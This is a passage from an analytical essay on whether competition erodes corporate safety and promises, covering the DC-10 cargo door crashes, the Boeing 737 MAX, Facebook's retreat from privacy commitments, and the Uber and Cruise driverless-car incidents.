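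McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 tankers for the US Air Force, and Lockheed built 250 L-1011s. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on the program and never made another airliner. John Newhouse's history of the airliner business, *The Sporty Game* (1982), describes the competition between them as a disaster for both companies.

### The cargo door

Most cabin doors are larger than their frames and close from the inside, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, which left more room for cargo but meant only the latches held them closed.

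An electric motor turned four hooks around rollers on the sill. If the hooks went all the way, pressure on the door pushed them further shut. If they stopped short, the pressure pushed back through the mechanism onto two bolts, which would eventually break. The baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each hook, closed a small vent in the door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the hooks had stopped short, the pins should have jammed against them and kept the handle from closing, leaving the vent open so that the cabin couldn't build up pressure. But the rods connecting these parts could bend, so a strong person could force the handle down.

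Losing a cargo door could leave a DC-10's pilots unable to control the tail, because the control cables ran through the cabin floor and the floor could collapse. When the door came off, the hold lost pressure almost instantly while the cabin above was still pressurized. At 11,000 feet, with the cabin still near sea-level pressure, the difference is about 5 pounds per square inch, or 3.5 tonnes on each square meter of floor. The vents between the cabin and the hold were too small to relieve it.

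McDonnell Douglas had an early warning in 1970, when a cargo door blew out during a pressure test and the floor gave way. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, the FAA told the company to correct the problem, and the company added the vent in the door.

After the DC-10 entered service, three airlines reported that the motors sometimes failed to drive the hooks. On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas advised airlines to fit thicker wiring to give the motors more power. Its notice listed flight delays as the consequence of the fault.

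### Windsor, 1972

Thirteen days later a handler in Detroit could not close the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, so he pushed the handle down with his knee. The vent was slightly crooked, and he showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. Near Windsor, Ontario, the door tore off, the floor partly collapsed, and the pilots lost the rudder and most of their control over the aircraft's pitch. They got back to Detroit by varying the thrust of the wing engines. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973).

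The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents but cannot issue orders. It recommended that the FAA require a handle that could not be closed unless the pins were in place, and some protection for the floor if a door was lost.

Fifteen days after Windsor, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, wrote a memorandum to his supervisor. Convair built the DC-10's fuselage and doors for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate thought it inevitable that more doors would come open over the next 20 years and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. He wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a real correction. Convair's managers did not dispute his facts but decided not to raise the matter, partly because Convair might then have had to pay for the changes. The memorandum became public only through the lawsuits that followed the Paris crash.

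Applegate's memorandum, now a standard example of a warning that managers ignored, added little to what McDonnell Douglas and the FAA already knew. Both knew that a door had failed in 1970 and another in 1972, that the floor had collapsed each time, and that the cables controlling the tail ran through it.

### The order that the FAA did not issue

When the FAA finds a dangerous fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a public order that every operator of the aircraft must obey. Manufacturers can also issue service bulletins, but airlines may ignore them. After Windsor the FAA drafted a directive on the DC-10's door but did not release it. McDonnell Douglas had proposed issuing bulletins instead and treating them as mandatory, and the FAA agreed. Time called this a "gentleman's agreement". MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a blog article, names the two men usually held responsible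 for it: John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, and Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division.

The company had an obvious reason to prefer bulletins, since a directive would have shown every airline choosing between two similar aircraft that the government considered one of them unsafe. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* adds that the bulletin meant to stop handlers from forcing the door did not carry the "alert" label used for urgent safety matters.

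Under the arrangement, many airlines made the changes and retrained their ground staff, but the FAA had no power to make the others do so, and nobody was responsible for checking.

One of the changes was a metal support plate that kept a handler from forcing the handle down. McDonnell Douglas was supposed to fit it to a DC-10 it was about to deliver to Turkish Airlines, and the company's records showed the plate as installed. But someone had only started some crude related work on the door and never fitted the plate. At some point someone had also set the locking pins wrongly, so the handle would close without unusual force even when the hooks were not fully shut.

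### Paris, 1974

On 3 March 1974 that aircraft took off from Paris for London, nearly full because a strike had grounded British Airways. About ten minutes later the rear cargo door came off and the floor collapsed, throwing six passengers out. The DC-10 crashed into a forest 77 seconds after the door opened, killing all 346 people on board.

| | Windsor, June 1972 | Paris, March 1974 |
| --- | --- | --- |
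| Height when the door opened | 11,750 feet | About 11,000 feet |
| How far short the latch motor's shaft stopped | 19 mm | 19.5 mm |
| Force needed to close the handle | A push with the knee | Nothing unusual |
| Cockpit warning light | Off | Off |
| Floor above the hold | Empty lounge | Rows of occupied seats |
| Cables to the tail | Some cut or jammed | All the elevator and stabilizer cables cut |
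| Deaths | 0 of 67 | 346 of 346 |

The weight on the floor probably explains why the two cases ended differently. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found the same lack of venting in both, but a lightly loaded floor in 1972 and a heavily loaded one in 1974. The first crew survived partly because the lounge was empty.

The FAA issued a directive on 6 March 1974, three days after the crash. It also began closely monitoring whether airlines complied, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1974), a letter to the FAA's head. The FAA was still amending the directive in late 1975, when it covered every DC-10 (*Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes*, 1975).

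A directive in 1972 would probably have made the Paris crash much less likely, though it might not have prevented it. The French commission of inquiry thought the lack of a directive important, and recommended that authorities use binding directives whenever safety is seriously at risk, whatever the cost. A directive would have made the door a legal matter for the manufacturer, the airline and government inspectors in several countries. It would also have drawn attention to the hole in the door through which ground staff could check the pins by eye, which nobody looked through at Paris. But the records already showed the missing plate as fitted, and they could have falsely shown compliance with a directive too. The second NTSB recommendation matters at least as much. Larger vents or a stronger floor might have let the pilots keep control even after losing the door, but nobody had made that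 change by 1974.

### How much the race explains

The DC-10 fits the prediction that safety falls when rivals are closely matched better than any other case so far. The company knew the door was weak, had a correction available, and chose the form of correction that would do it the least harm in competing for orders. Unlike de Havilland, it could not claim ignorance after June 1972.

Lockheed was in the same race, but no L-1011 was ever lost through a cargo door. In 1976, however, its president admitted to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had made millions of dollars in secret payments to sell the L-1011 in Japan. The race put both firms under pressure, but it did not determine what kind of misconduct each would commit.

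The race also cannot explain why the correction was so poor. McDonnell Douglas had strong commercial reasons to prevent another door from opening, since a crash would cost it far more in orders than a directive would. A firm weighing its interests calmly would have fitted the plates and checked that they were in place. More plausibly, the company persuaded itself after Windsor, where everyone survived, that the remaining risk was small. Merck's staff were similarly tempted to believe a reassuring theory, though their evidence was much more ambiguous.

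### The 737 MAX

Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737. Then American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbuses, and in August 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that pressure to catch up with Airbus affected the whole program. One of the program's main goals was to avoid simulator training, which is expensive for airlines, for pilots who already flew the 737. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training proved necessary.

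The larger engines tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down automatically. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault and judged the result catastrophic. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more scrutiny and more training. In 2016 the company got the FAA's consent to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

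A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to handle the fault but let the aircraft keep flying, even though it estimated that December that 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft for 20 months or more. Boeing behaved much as the models predict for a capable follower with a great deal to lose, but haste explains only part of its behavior. Connecting a second sensor would not have taken years. The evidence points more strongly to the promise about training, which was a way of competing on price and gave Boeing's staff a reason to play down the system that pilots most needed to know about.

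### What a regulator adds when it defers to the firm

A regulator can add knowledge that the firm lacks, and it can compel the firm to act on what both of them know. In the Comet's case, British regulators lacked the knowledge. Aircraft makers held four of the Air Registration Board's 18 seats and airlines held another four, but there is no sign that this bias was to blame. The Board's engineers believed the same thing about fatigue as de Havilland's. The Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board both advised the minister in favor of resuming flights, but their opinions were less independent than they appeared, because Brabazon sat on both boards and both relied on the same committee's work. Hall was also a member of the Air Safety Board, and he found the cause only once he was assigned to investigate it with his own staff and equipment. It probably helped that his staff knew almost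 nothing about the Comet's design and at first disagreed sharply with de Havilland about how to read the tests.

Cohen considered whether the Board should inspect aircraft parts itself instead of supervising the makers' inspectors. He decided against this because duplicating inspections would add expense and might weaken the makers' sense of responsibility. For routine work he was probably right, and flying became much safer over the following decades under systems of this kind. Delegation works less well for new designs, where the firm's experts may all make the same mistake, and for decisions with a lot of the firm's money at stake.

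After Windsor, the FAA knew enough about the DC-10 to act and had already written an order, but did not release it. With the MAX, it lacked both the knowledge and the willingness to force action to some degree. Boeing employees did much of the checking, the FAA's own engineers did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become during development, and managers were reluctant to ground the aircraft after the first crash.

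A deferential regulator also changes what a firm expects. The FDA's two-month rule left Pfizer nothing to gain by applying early, whereas McDonnell Douglas found in 1972 that it could negotiate with its regulator. A company that expects to negotiate has less reason to correct a fault before anyone asks. A deferential regulator's certificate may even do some harm, because airlines and passengers take it as proof of an independent check and look less closely themselves.

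After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do its certification work and forbade manufacturers to interfere with them. The law still let company employees do this work, since the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to replace them.

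## Facebook's privacy promises as its rivals fell away

Unlike an airliner maker, a social network can change its product overnight without anyone's approval. In Facebook's early years, the main thing holding the company to its privacy promises was the risk that users would leave for a rival. By 2014 most of those rivals had closed or shrunk to almost nothing. Facebook is therefore a good test of the prediction that once a firm's rivals are gone, it stops keeping the promises it made to win customers.

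### How the market tipped

People join a social network mainly because their friends use it. Suppose a student has 55 friends on network A and 45 on network B, and the two are otherwise identical. She joins A, which makes A slightly more attractive to everyone who knows her. Small leads grow this way until nearly everyone is on one network and the market has tipped. B can still win her with a better feature, such as stronger privacy, if she values it more than having 10 extra friends on the network. Once A has 95 of her friends and B has 5, she would have to value it more than having 90 extra friends there. Quality can therefore decide the contest early on but hardly matters later. Even if all 100 friends would rather all be on B, none of them gains by moving first.

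Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and at first admitted mostly students. In 2006 it had 12 million users, while Myspace had about 100 million. But students cared whether their classmates were on the site, not how many strangers were, so Facebook could become dominant one campus at a time. It overtook Myspace in April 2008, according to a 2020 antitrust complaint by New York and 47 other jurisdictions. By the end of 2011, Facebook had 156 million US users, who spent an average of 441 minutes a month on it. Myspace had 27 million, who averaged 10 minutes, so Americans spent about 250 times as much total time on Facebook.

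Facebook's managers understood how this worked. In October 2008 a vice president wrote that one of his goals was to "tip every single major market where FB hasn't yet tipped". In January 2012 another manager called better photo features "one of the most important ways we can make switching costs very high". The states chose these messages for their lawsuit against Facebook, which a judge dismissed before trial in 2021, mainly because the states had waited too long to sue.

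### Privacy as a selling point

Every social network was free, so they competed on quality. Srinivasan (2019) argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* that privacy was a large part of that quality. Anyone could see a new Myspace profile by default, while Facebook showed profiles only to friends and classmates. News reports also linked Myspace to sexual assaults and suicides. Srinivasan treats personal data as the price of using Facebook, and argues that Facebook won by taking less data than its rivals, then took more once people had nowhere else to go.

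She follows one promise from Facebook's 2004 privacy policy, which stated that the company did "not and will not use cookies to collect private information". A cookie is a small file containing an identification number, which a website stores in a visitor's browser. A site can normally read only its own cookies, so a newspaper knows only what people read on its own pages. But if the newspaper adds a piece of Facebook's code to its pages, each visitor's browser also contacts Facebook, which receives its own cookie and the address of the article. Advertising companies already tracked people this way, but they saw only a number, while Facebook could attach a real name to it.

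Facebook had already weakened the promise by February 2006. The passages that Srinivasan quotes from the 2006 and 2007 policies no longer contain that sentence, though they still describe cookies only as a way to recognize users who have logged in. Facebook therefore dropped its broadest wording while it was still far behind Myspace.

### The retreat over Beacon

On 6 November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which showed people what their friends had bought or read on other websites. Partners such as the film rental company Blockbuster installed Facebook's code on their sites. When someone rented a film, a box appeared offering to share the news with their friends, and Facebook treated anyone who did not click "No, Thanks" as having agreed. The campaign group MoveOn collected 50,000 signatures against Beacon within days, and the retailer Overstock pulled out.

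A Facebook vice president, Chamath Palihapitiya, told The New York Times that Facebook received no information about purchases that users declined to share. Hours later a security researcher, Stefan Berteau, showed that it did receive this information, and that Beacon also recorded the activity of people who had logged out or had never had an account. Facebook confirmed his findings within days. On 5 December Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, apologized and let users turn Beacon off, and the company later closed it down. At the time of the apology, Myspace still had about twice as many users as Facebook.

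### A vote that users could not win

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms so it could keep using material people had deleted. After another outcry it restored the old terms, and on 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on future policy changes. Zuckerberg told reporters the company "can't just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission".

Facebook promised a vote on any proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of all active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory. Product decisions were exempt from the start.

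| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Voters' choice | What Facebook did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 60 million | About 75% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 270 million | 87% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 668,872 | 300 million | 88% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |

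Facebook treated a 2009 vote backing the company's documents as valid even though turnout missed its 30% threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009) reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider a lower threshold for future votes. Facebook never set one, and when voters rejected its documents in 2012, it applied the 30% rule.

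The December 2012 proposal included abolishing the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) said the company wanted to do this because triggering a vote with a fixed number of comments rewarded quantity over quality. He had a point, since the 7,000 comments needed to force a vote represented one user in 25,000 when the system began and one in more than 140,000 by late 2012. But Facebook's growth also made votes harder to win. The 300 million votes required were more than twice the number of ballots cast in that year's US presidential election, as Engadget noted in *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012).

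Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that Facebook emailed more than a billion people about the December vote. Srinivasan's claim that Facebook did not want anyone to take part is therefore probably unfair, as are some users' complaints that nobody had told them about it. The turnout requirement was a bigger obstacle than any lack of publicity, because everyone who ignored the vote in effect sided with the company. Even a threshold of 1% would have required about 10 million votes, 15 times as many as users ever cast.

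Researchers called Facebook's user voting system "democracy theatre" as early as April 2009, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Facebook had already held one vote in which turnout was about a hundredth of the required level, so by 2012 it knew the safeguard could not work. It could have fixed this by polling a random sample of users and accepting the result.

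### From the Like button to advertising

In April 2010 Facebook offered other websites a "Like" button, which readers could click to recommend a page to their friends. More than 50,000 sites added the button and related tools within a week. The button, like Beacon, was Facebook's code, so it contacted Facebook whenever the page loaded, even if nobody clicked it.

For four years researchers found that Facebook received browsing data this way, and the company repeatedly promised not to use the data for advertising. In November 2010 a Dutch researcher, Arnold Roosendaal, showed that the button tracked people without Facebook accounts. Facebook blamed a bug. In May 2011 its chief technology officer, Bret Taylor, told The Wall Street Journal that the cookies were not for tracking. That September an Australian, Nik Cubrilovic, showed that they still identified users who had logged out. Facebook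 changed the cookies and told CBS News that it did not use information from the buttons to target ads. This was a narrower promise than the one it made in 2004, when it undertook not to collect the information at all.

On 12 June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target ads. By then its code was on about 30% of the million most visited websites. Users could ask, through an advertising industry website, not to see ads based on this data, but they could not stop Facebook from collecting it. Many had turned on a browser setting called Do Not Track, which asks websites not to follow them. In 2013 Facebook's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, had justified ignoring these requests by saying that the company did not use the data for advertising. Facebook kept ignoring the requests after June 2014, when this was no longer true.

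### Regulators in place of voters

When Facebook prepared to end the votes, it argued that regulators now held it to account. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) cited a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, and to have an outside auditor check its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000, according to eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved*.

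One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement, partly because he doubted that it covered everything Facebook told its users (Hunton's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement*). His doubt was justified, because the order dealt mainly with sharing what people had put on Facebook and did not stop the company from using their browsing on other sites for ads two years later.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called a record, to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. The penalty was about an eighth of its 2017 revenue. Another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement did little about what Facebook had gained from its data practices. The company reported strong earnings on the day of the announcement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business Takeaways from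 the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019). An outside check did replace the threat of losing users, but the large penalty took seven years and was for breaking a different promise.

### WhatsApp and DoubleClick

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for nearly $19 billion, according to NAAG (2020), the association of US state attorneys general. WhatsApp collected very little data about its users, and its co-founder Jan Koum told them on the day of the announcement that nothing would change for them. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising on Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ads, but they could not opt out of the sharing itself.

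When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match WhatsApp users with Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known at the time that this was possible, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Facebook said its errors were not intentional. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price and did not affect the approval.

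Other WhatsApp promises lasted longer. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting all messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. It carried no ads until 2025, when it added them outside private chats. Its users can leave more easily than Facebook's, because their contacts are stored on their phones. In January 2021, after WhatsApp told users to accept new terms, millions joined its rivals Signal and Telegram, and WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting the terms by three months.

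Google similarly promised not to combine browsing records from DoubleClick, an advertising company it bought in 2008, with people's names or other personal details unless they opted in. It dropped the promise from its privacy policy in 2016, explaining that people now used several devices. Google had dominated web search throughout those eight years, so a lack of rivals may have made the change possible but does not explain its timing.

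### Did the loss of rivals make the difference?

The best evidence for Srinivasan's argument became public a year after her paper. In the summer of 2011, Google launched a social network, Google+, while Facebook was planning to stop people from removing their names from photos in which others had "tagged" them. According to the states' complaint, a Facebook executive wrote that "IF ever there was a time to AVOID controversy", it was while the world was comparing the two services, and suggested saving contentious changes "until the direct competitive comparisons begin to die down". Facebook dropped several of the planned changes and continued to let people remove tags.

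One message about photo tags shows an executive treating privacy as something to offer while users had an alternative. It cannot explain a decade of decisions, but the dates of the main ones mostly fit that pattern.

| Year | Main rival | What Facebook tried to change | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Myspace, about twice as large | Tracking and publishing purchases through Beacon | Retreated within a month |
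| 2009 | Myspace, already overtaken | Keeping rights to deleted material | Retreated within weeks and promised votes |
| 2011 | Google+, newly launched | Ending the removal of photo tags | Dropped the plan |
| 2012 | Google+, failing to catch on | Ending the votes | Went ahead against 88% of voters |
| 2014 | No close rival | Using browsing data for ads | Went ahead |

Competition alone doesn't explain the 2009 retreat well, because Facebook had overtaken Myspace ten months earlier and still gave users more than they had asked for. When Google+ appeared, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that "for the first time, we have real competition". If only competition had restrained Facebook, it could have started using browsing data for ads in 2010, before Google+ existed, but it waited until 2014.

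How visible each change was to users explains the table almost as well as competition does. Beacon announced people's purchases to their friends, so users noticed at once. The 2014 change affected only which ads they saw, so it was much easier to miss. The 2012 vote helps to separate the two explanations. Facebook ended user voting publicly, although most of those who voted were opposed, and apparently suffered little for it.

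Mobile phones also changed the business. Apps do not share cookies with the phone's browser, and advertisers wanted to know whether an ad seen on a phone led to a purchase on a computer. Facebook could tell them, because people logged in to it on both. It had also gone public in May 2012, and investors expected its revenue to grow. This explains why the data became more valuable, but not how Facebook could abandon an assurance it had repeated for years without losing its users.

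Users probably cared somewhat about privacy, though not enough to leave a network their friends used. In a 2010 Gallup poll that Srinivasan cites, 67% of Americans thought advertisers should not be able to target them by their browsing. In a 2018 customer satisfaction survey, Facebook scored below almost every US airline, yet it was still gaining users. Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) is a reply to Srinivasan by an early Facebook user who had not read the company's statements as promises. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) took the low turnout as a sign that many users were indifferent to their right to vote. But users had little reason to cast a vote that could not bind anyone, and staying on a network where all their friends were is weak evidence of what they thought of its privacy policy.

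Facebook already wanted browsing data in 2007, before it had won, when it was well behind Myspace. The later loss of rivals let it break its promise without losing many users, while the growth of mobile advertising probably determined when it did so. This supports a modest version of the fourth prediction.

### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

Srinivasan's argument assumes that Facebook held a monopoly, which the FTC tried to prove in court. It sued in December 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta, as the company is now called, holds a monopoly today. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* that it might once have made sense to separate social networking from other social media, but that the distinction had since broken down. Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

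The ruling leaves open whether Facebook had a monopoly in 2012 and 2014, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case* points out, so it is compatible with Srinivasan's account of those years. But it suggests that Facebook's decisive lead was less permanent than it looked. The new competition may do little for privacy. Video feeds like TikTok's work better the more the company knows about each viewer, so these rivals have a reason to collect more data.

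The FTC appealed. In August 2026 Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC again asked the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. A separate lawsuit by users, also on appeal, is closer to Srinivasan's argument. The users claim that Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

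## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

When a driverless car hits someone, people can see the harm and trace it within minutes, whereas few Facebook users could tell when the company started using their browsing for ads. The firms building these cars therefore have a strong reason to be careful. Some also believed that the market would have room for only one of them. Travis Kalanick, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, said in August 2016 that unless Uber was at least "tied for first" it would be "no longer a thing", as Fortune (2016) reported. In February 2018 he told a jury that self-driving cars were winner-take-all, according to Law360's *Kalanick Tells Jury Self-Driving Cars Are 'Winner-Take-All'*.

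Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, led throughout. Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, was close behind by 2023, while Uber was a follower.

The three companies' safety commitments differed mainly in who could check them. Uber required a trained operator in every test car, with hands hovering over the wheel and no phone, but only Uber could see whether operators complied. Cruise was legally required to give the federal government a full description of its crashes. Waymo calls the safety of the communities it serves "paramount", and since 2024 it has published figures that let outsiders compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

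### What Uber's software detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with an operator behind the wheel. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

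| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it predicted she would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
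| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking. The delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, though no alert sounded during it. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard unless that could prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit her at 39 miles per hour.

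The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, assuming perfect sensors. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman 17 times and hit her at under 10 miles per hour the other three. Uber solved both problems after the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

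The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, who logged events on a tablet. This left no second person in the car to notice if the driver was watching television. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

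Uber had a camera pointed at every operator but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car.

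Uber could probably have defended each of these decisions on its own. The software could hold back from braking because a person was there to brake, and one person could do two jobs because the tablet made logging easier. But together the decisions made safety depend on one person staying attentive during a dull task, which people are known to do badly.

There is good evidence that Uber's managers felt pressure to catch up. Kalanick testified that Uber was lagging and that he became unhappy with its pace, according to Reuters' *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial* (2018). He promised nearly $600 million to a team led by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer he had hired from Waymo, if it met technical milestones. Levandowski had written to him about finding a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can", according to trial messages that Hawkins quotes.

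The evidence linking that pressure to the death is weaker. Kalanick had resigned as chief executive in June 2017, a few months before Uber cut the second operator, and Levandowski's message was not about test drivers. The strongest evidence is Uber's own explanation for the cut, which was that it wanted more cars on the road. That fits a gamble by a firm that is behind, as does Boeing's conduct with the 737 MAX, but the NTSB blamed Uber's safety culture, not its rivalry with Waymo.

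Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later with two operators, a system that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. In December 2020 it sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion, according to Contrary Research.

Kalanick predicted that Uber could not survive without the technology, but so far it has. The company has agreed to carry other firms' robotaxis (driverless taxis) on its network, and its current chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, does not expect a winner-takes-all market, according to Wccftech. Uber may have taken its risks for a lead that was less decisive than Kalanick believed.

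### Cruise's incomplete account

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and hoped it would bring in $1 billion a year by 2025. In 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials (Fortune, 2024). Cruise's fleet shrank by half after one of its cars collided with a fire truck that August.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which could not avoid hitting her too. The car stopped, but its software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. It dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had no reason to move.

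By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The employees who briefed the city, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

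Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the findings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Managers had been "fixated" on correcting news reports that Cruise's car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident.

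That conclusion is more convincing for the meetings than for the written reports. NHTSA's form asked for a description of events after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging on 3 October and again on 11 October. It did not describe the dragging until 3 November, ten days after losing its permits, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. However, Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, which makes it less likely that it was trying to hide the dragging.

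Cruise paid small fines, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case, while GM lost $3.5 billion on Cruise in 2023 alone, according to *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise* (Harrison, 2024). Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It stopped driving nationwide, its chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and it laid off 900 workers.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business after putting in more than $10 billion (Mathews 2024). GM cited the time and money needed to expand "in an increasingly competitive market" (quoted by S&P Global). Cruise had lost a year to the accident, while Waymo kept growing.

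Competition only partly explains Cruise's silence, since Intel also kept quiet about a fault in 1994, when it had no close rival. But Cruise was trying to expand quickly in a city whose officials already doubted it, so a headline about a dragged pedestrian threatened the company more than it would have threatened a slower-growing one.

### How Waymo's safety figures work

In 2009 Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo. It did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in the Phoenix area. In May 2023 Waymo was giving only about 10,000 rides a week, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

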